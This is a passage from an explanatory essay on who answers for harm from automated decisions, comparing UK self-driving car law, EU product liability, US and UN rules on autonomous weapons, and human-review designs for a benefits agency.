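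None of this would help the family much. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover lost income on its own, so the family could not claim its missing benefits from the supplier this way. The director and the caseworker would not be liable under the directive either, because neither manufactured the software.

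### From the driver to the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the operator more explicitly than any of these EU rules. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel legally, and at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, without anyone monitoring the road. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, must take general responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job.

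The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. She still has to be fit to drive, insure the car and make sure child passengers wear seat belts. The car may issue a "transition demand", a signal to take control within a set time. Once that time is up, she is responsible for the driving again, whether or not she has responded.

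The immunity does not cover people who are supposed to watch a car's driving. It would not have protected a safety driver like the one prosecuted after the fatal crash in Tempe, because a car that needs constant monitoring fails the test for authorisation. The Act therefore avoids letting a company treat a car as driving itself while relying on a person's attention to keep it safe. It also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse drivers about whether they need to watch the road.

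If an authorised car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds relevant information, and senior managers can be prosecuted too. After an accident, a 2018 law requires the insurer to compensate the victim before recovering the money from whoever was at fault.

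Under this division, if a self-driving car kills a pedestrian by driving in a way that would be criminal for a human, there may be nobody to convict of dangerous driving. The company would face regulatory penalties, and perhaps prosecution for corporate manslaughter or withholding information. Accountability would be clear, but some bereaved families may feel that a fine is not enough.

The immunity does not yet protect anyone, because no driver can be a user-in-charge until the authorisation scheme starts. In June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for implementing the Act in full. It also planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026, under separate permits.

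The Act is the closest legal equivalent of design B. A company accepts responsibility before anything goes wrong, and the public knows which company it is. But the Act relies on a regulator with the power to take vehicles off the road. The director in design B would answer mostly to her own employer unless someone outside the agency had similar power over her system.

### Weapons under US policy

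The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the law of war still applies. States are responsible for what their armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations. Commanders can be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their troops were committing crimes and failed to prevent them. But a weapon can't commit a crime, so this rule may not cover a commander whose weapon kills civilians without anyone intending it.

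The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by approving a strike, or by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that selects its own targets. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the policy had never required a human in the loop or used that phrase.

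The directive relies mainly on control of the whole system. Before formal development begins, three senior officials must approve a weapon that will select and attack targets without further human involvement, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Developers must test it in realistic conditions. The weapon must finish attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it needs testing again.

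Officials can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, and most weapons that attack only targets a human has selected don't need it. Having a human select the targets can therefore exempt a weapon from the closest scrutiny, just as a token approver once offered a way around the GDPR. Whether that matters depends on how carefully the human selects the targets.

After a bad strike, investigators could find out who approved the weapon for service and who ordered its use. The directive does not settle how to divide responsibility among these officials, the commander, and the operator. As internal policy, it also gives victims no right to sue.

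The 2023 version of the directive was still current when the Congressional Research Service published its *Defense Primer* in March 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so outsiders can consult only the 2023 version.

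The armed forces are meanwhile planning for less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future shift from humans starting actions to AI starting them while humans monitor. It warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

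Congress may put some of the directive's language into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. "Ultimate" suggests that a human will always have to answer, but it is unclear whether that would be the commander who chose the weapon or the operator who had seconds to stop it.

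Allied governments use similar phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". NATO's wording comes closer to accountability because it covers responsibility as well as human involvement, but it doesn't identify who is responsible.

### What states have agreed at the United Nations

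Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. Another calls for weapons to operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not binding, but they place accountability with the chain of command, not only with the person who fires.

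The convention's expert group later turned to a more detailed text based on "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes the group's final report as setting out "elements for an instrument". The "context-appropriate" wording allows people to exercise control by giving individual approval in one situation and by limiting place, time and target in another. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes it harder to show afterwards that someone exercised too little control.

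The United States and Russia had several safeguards removed in the last stage of drafting, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. The draft no longer requires a human to verify AI-selected targets before a strike, or weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

The loss of the other two requirements may matter as much for accountability as the loss of human verification, which was the focus of public concern. Removing human verification makes in-the-loop oversight less likely, and removing predictability weakens the main alternative, setting limits in advance.

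States met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any of its 128 members can block one. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The expert group will recommend whether any accord should be binding.

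Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before. As of December 2026, the conference's decision does not give anyone a new duty to answer for an autonomous weapon.

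### The regimes compared

The table extends designs A and B beyond the benefits agency to cars, weapons and other products.

| Regime | Who answers | Status in December 2026 | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer, but not the individual overseer | In force, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Approvers need competence, authority and support | Possible if someone can monitor, override and stop the system |
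| GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment | Controller, including a company whose score largely determines the decision | In force | Avoids Article 22 only if the approver has real influence | Needs a basis in law, contract or consent, with safeguards |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer, for injury and property damage | Applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026 | An approver's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim | The manufacturer is liable, but the director usually is not |
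| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised company, or the user after the time to take over has run out | Passed, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | A person who must monitor the driving gets no immunity | The company accepts responsibility in advance |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Officials, commanders and operators, with no fixed division between them | 2023 version, with an update ordered | Permitted but not required, and often exempt from senior review | Permitted after senior review and testing, unless exempt |
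| UN expert group's text | Nobody beyond those already answerable under the law of war | Not binding, with work continuing until 2028 | The draft no longer requires human verification of targets | Compatible with the text, but predictability is no longer required |

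## Which decisions need individual approval, and which need limits set in advance?

Current law mostly leaves organisations to choose which decisions a person should approve one by one. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that they cannot choose well until they know what they want human control for. She describes five common purposes, which call for different arrangements:

- *Safety.* People prevent mistakes that the machine would make. Whether they should make the final decision, watch the system or only choose where to use it depends on what works best in practice.
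- *Responsibility.* Someone has to answer for harm. An organisation can put that person at almost any stage of the system's life, and even an arbitrary choice may do if it is clear.
- *Dignity.* Some people think it degrading for a machine to decide that a person should die or go without medical care. On most versions of this view, a human must take the last step.
- *Democratic consent.* The people whom a system affects need to understand it well enough to accept or challenge its decisions, so part of the control has to lie with them.
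- *Institutional stability.* The appearance of control can keep the public's trust. A person behind the wheel of a self-driving car may reassure pedestrians without making the car any safer.

An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and defeat another. Suppose tests at the benefits agency show that caseworkers reverse more of the software's correct decisions than its wrong ones. Letting caseworkers decide would then be less safe, but a claimant may still feel degraded if software alone takes away her income. She can question the director in design B, but that doesn't address the feeling. If a caseworker signs every letter without reading the files, the signature may maintain public trust in the agency, but it sends the family's questions to someone who can't answer them.

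Arbitrarily choosing someone to answer for harm can't make that person blameworthy. Davidovic partly allows for this, since she thinks the responsible person probably needs to know enough about the system to form a justified belief about its output.

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that policies on military AI need a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control. PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, lists its three headings as the purposes of human engagement (why a person takes part), its types (what kind of part they play) and its targets (what exactly the policy governs). These headings also work outside warfare. For example, a benefits agency could replace "A human must oversee benefit decisions", which covers none of the headings properly, with "To prevent wrongful hardship, a caseworker decides every case in which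 a family would lose its only income", which covers all three.

### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that policymakers may want a person to play. One person often plays several at once. The last column of the table applies this list to the benefits agency.

| Role | What the person does | Must she approve each decision? |
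|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes factual errors, adjusts for unusual circumstances, counters bias | Only where she can learn something the software lacks |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | No, but someone must be watching |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for a decision | No, if she gives them on request and knows the real ones |
| Dignitary | Treats the claimant as a person | Probably |
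| Accountability | Bears liability or censure | No |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risk | No |
| Friction | Slows the system down | No, a daily cap on stops does the same |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | No, other work would do |
| Interface | Connects users to the system | No, only when claimants need help |

Most of these roles do not require a person to approve every decision, but correcting errors sometimes does. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can correct the estimate. Individual approval is less likely to catch bias, because a caseworker is unlikely to notice from her own files that the software wrongly stops payments to one group twice as often as to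 others.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check. If no reply came, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 per cent were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so review may not account for the whole gap. After a class action, the state committed to having a person involved in every fraud finding. That was probably an improvement, but adding a reviewer is not enough when almost half of the reviewed findings are wrong.

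Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold a person responsible if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Someone who lacks these may be only a "liability sponge", Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a person who takes on legal and moral liability. She is also a moral crumple zone if taking on that liability protects someone else. Crootof and colleagues therefore want policymakers to regulate the whole system of human and machine, and to stop carelessly inserting a person into it.

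### Responsibility within a person's ability

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn a similar idea into a requirement for engineers. Their paper *Meaningful human control* translates tracking and tracing into four properties that a system and the people who run it should have together.

The agency's software should have an explicit domain of use that covers what it should do as well as what it can do. For example, the software can stop a dying man's payments, so the director should state whether it is allowed to do so.

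People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of who does what. If the software's designers assume that caseworkers confirm each claimant's identity, and caseworkers assume that the software does, nobody checks whether the wages belong to someone else.

The property that matters most for accountability concerns the balance between responsibility, authority and ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from research on human–machine systems by Frank Flemisch and others. As a formula, it is:

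responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what she has the authority to control, and should have authority only over what she is able to control. Being able to control something takes time and information as well as skill. A manager who signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations without taking part in the assessment has authority but lacks the ability to use it properly.

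Each caseworker in design A has authority over 20,000 decisions a year but, at half an hour per decision, has time to check only about 3,000 properly. Giving caseworkers more authority to reject recommendations would only widen this gap.

The formula sets only upper limits, so an agency in which nobody was responsible for anything would satisfy it. It could also excuse a director who never asked how the software performed in tests, unless her ability includes what she could reasonably have found out.

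The remaining property helps with the first of these problems by requiring explicit links between people and outcomes. A forward link means that anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system knows at the time that she is responsible for it. A backward link means that an investigator can easily trace a harmful outcome to the human decisions behind it. The agency would therefore have to record who chose the rules and settings, as well as who approved the case. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

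What a caseworker can do also depends on people she never meets. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes three levels, ordered by distance from the action. The closest level includes the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The next includes designers, trainers and the environment in which the system operates. The furthest includes government, regulators and society.

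Calvert adds two ideas that receive little attention in the four properties. One is how control improves over time. People close to a system learn from experience, while those further away change it deliberately, as when the director rewrites a rule after an audit. Caseworkers can learn from experience only if someone tells them which of their decisions were wrong. The other is redundancy, a backup safeguard in case the first fails, which Calvert finds missing from the theory of meaningful human control.

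The framework helps an organisation find everyone who can influence a system. It helps less with deciding how much control each of them should have, which Calvert leaves to specialists in each field. He built it from existing research, and the article does not test it in a working organisation.

### Sorting the decisions

An organisation can turn these ideas into rules about particular decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules for weapons. The "if" part describes the mission, where the weapon will operate and how it performs its task, and the "then" part sets the level of human control required. Calvert summarises three policies from their work that such rules could combine. "Boxed autonomy" keeps a system within set limits, "denied autonomy" reserves critical decisions for a person, and "supervised autonomy" has people monitor the system throughout. Design A is denied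 autonomy, and design B is mostly boxed autonomy.

Individual approval is most useful when a mistake would do serious or lasting harm and the reviewer can get relevant information that the software lacks. Limits set in advance suit decisions that are numerous, similar and easy to reverse. They are also useful for dealing with faults that show up only across many cases.

For some serious decisions, the reviewer has no time or information to improve them. Approval then does little more than record who approved the decision, so the organisation has to rely on limits set in advance or not let the machine make the decision.

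For the benefits agency, the rules might be:

- If a stop would leave a household with no other income, a caseworker decides.
- If the case for stopping rests on a single record, or the software's score is close to the threshold, a caseworker decides.
- If neither applies, the software decides within the director's limits, and the family can appeal before the payment stops.

The agency could also copy Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default for weapons by having caseworkers decide each kind of case until an audit shows that the software handles it well.

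### The same hours, spent differently

The rules create a mixed design, and we can estimate how much staff time it might take. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose caseworkers in design A spend two of their nearly five minutes per case reading the file, and the rest opening it and recording the result. Reading 80,000 files would therefore take about 2,670 hours a year.

In the mixed design, caseworkers spend thirty minutes on each of 4,000 high-harm or borderline cases, which takes 2,000 hours. They spend another 500 hours auditing 1,000 randomly chosen stops at the same pace. The total of 2,500 hours is slightly less than before, but a caseworker now has time to call an employer and find out that the wages belong to someone else.

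Whether this protects more families than design A depends on how well the agency chooses the 4,000 cases. If it picked them at random from the 40,000 recommended stops, they would contain only about 200 of the 2,000 errors. If it selected cases in which one recommendation in five was wrong, they would contain 800, and caseworkers who caught three-quarters of those would protect 600 families. Design A would protect as many if caseworkers caught 30 per cent of all the errors, which is close to the rate implied by the experiment with student inspectors. The mixed design may therefore prevent no more errors than design A, although it lets the agency focus on those that would do the most harm.

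The clearer gain is that the agency learns how often it is wrong. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, the margin of error for a random sample of 1,000 is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

The audit's estimate will fall within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate 19 times out of 20. Across 40,000 recommended stops, that means roughly 1,450 to 2,550 wrong stops. Halving the margin would take an audit four times as large. Design A alone gives no such estimate, because its ordinary records show how often caseworkers disagreed with the software, not how often either was wrong.

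If the director's ceiling is 4 per cent and the audit finds 5, the margin of error means the difference could be due to chance. She should state beforehand what result will make her stop the system, or she will be able to argue about the statistics each time.

A random audit can miss errors that fall on a small group. If one stop in a hundred concerns someone with two part-time jobs, the sample will contain about ten such people, too few to reveal an error rate unless it is very high. The agency would have to audit extra cases from that group. Auditors also make mistakes. If they overlook one error in five, they will measure a true error rate of 5 per cent as 4 per cent, and the margin of error does not account for this.

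A thirty-minute review also achieves less if software decides what the reviewer sees. Armed forces are deploying agents based on language models to combine data and analyse intelligence, and Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that these agents may make it impossible to retain human judgement in the steps that lead to an attack. A similar agent at the benefits agency might summarise a file and leave out the employer's letter. A caseworker who studied the summary carefully could still approve the wrong decision, so she needs the original documents.

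### Making appeal easy

The mixed design leaves at least 75,000 cases without individual human judgement, and more if some of the audited cases are also among the 4,000. At least 35,000 of the unreviewed cases are stops. The case of the family with the stranger's wages could easily be one of them, because software can give a false match a very high confidence score.

Appeals must therefore be easy to make. The letter should identify the record that led to the decision, and a phone call should be enough to challenge it. Payments should continue until a person has considered the appeal, even though this means paying some people who do not qualify. The agency should never treat silence as an admission. Michigan in effect did so when people failed to answer its questionnaires.

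The agency would probably have enough staff time for this. Its four caseworkers work a total of 6,160 hours a year. Since they would no longer open and record 75,000 cases, they would have about 3,400 of those hours left for appeals, enough for about 3,400 appeals at an hour each.

Appeals cannot replace the audit, because people who are ill or cannot understand the letter may never appeal. If review leaves 1,400 wrong stops and only a quarter of the families appeal, the other 1,050 families will lose income they qualify for. When an appeal or audit reveals the cause of an error, such as confusion between similar names, the agency should check all its stops for the same fault instead of correcting only that file.

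### The three designs compared

The table assumes that the agency runs each design reasonably well, but gives design A no named director or audit.

| | Design A: a caseworker approves every case | Design B: limits set in advance | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can answer | The caseworker for her approval, but nobody clearly for the system | The director for the rules, limits and error rate | The director for the system and the choice of cases to review, and caseworkers for the cases they review |
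| What they can know | A little about each case, and little about patterns | Patterns and test results, but not a family's circumstances | Patterns from the audit, and the details of reviewed cases |
| How the agency finds errors | A caseworker notices, or a family complains | Audits, monitoring and complaints | Longer reviews, a random audit and appeals |
| How the family contests a decision | It asks the agency to overrule one of its own caseworkers | It appeals to the first person to look at the case | It appeals to someone who has not yet dealt with the case |
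| How blame can still go astray | The caseworker takes the blame for her workload or the software | The director takes the blame for a fault the supplier hid, or leaves before anyone asks | A caseworker takes the blame for a case she never saw, or everyone disputes who should have reviewed it |

### Handovers and written duties

A drawback of the mixed design is that it adds handovers. A rule sends some cases to caseworkers and lets others through, and auditors or appeal staff may then take over. Longo argues that the hardest ethical problems with crisis technology arise "at the joints", where screen design, organisational routines and the assumptions of law and policy meet.

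A handover of control can fail badly, as it did in August 2017, when the destroyer USS John McCain hit another vessel and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues recount that the captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station was steering. The Navy found the captain at fault, charged him with homicide, and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

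The most likely dispute at the agency is over a case that nobody reviewed. Suppose the software gives the false match between the family and the stranger a score of 97 per cent, and only matches below 95 per cent go to a caseworker. Nobody reviews this match, whereas in design A somebody would at least have had the file. The supplier can say that the agency chose the 95 per cent cut-off, the director can say that the score was wrong, and the manager can add that a higher cut-off would have sent the caseworkers more files than they could handle.

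Assigning duties in writing can settle much of this beforehand. The supplier might answer for the accuracy of its scores, and the director for the cut-off and any case that fits no category. The manager would answer for the time available for each review, and caseworkers only for the cases they reviewed. An auditor who doesn't report to the director would answer for the error rate estimate. The family could take its complaint to the director, who would have to find out which of the others had failed.

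The document should also cover what happens if the plan fails. If 4,600 cases qualify for review instead of 4,000, each gets only 26 minutes unless somebody provides more hours or holds back the extra stops. Without an instruction, caseworkers will probably rush the reviews.

Putting duties in writing does not give people the time or knowledge they need to carry them out. Establishing what happened in a particular case still requires good records, and the public may still blame whoever was closest to it. Longo warns that when organisations turn principles into procedures, the procedures may demonstrate control only on paper.

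Responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, so before anyone signs, the agency can check whether each person could carry out each of their duties, and remove or reassign any they couldn't. It would have to check again whenever the work changes. If the manager later cuts reviews from thirty minutes to ten, for example, the document will still require caseworkers to give reasons that they no longer have time to form.
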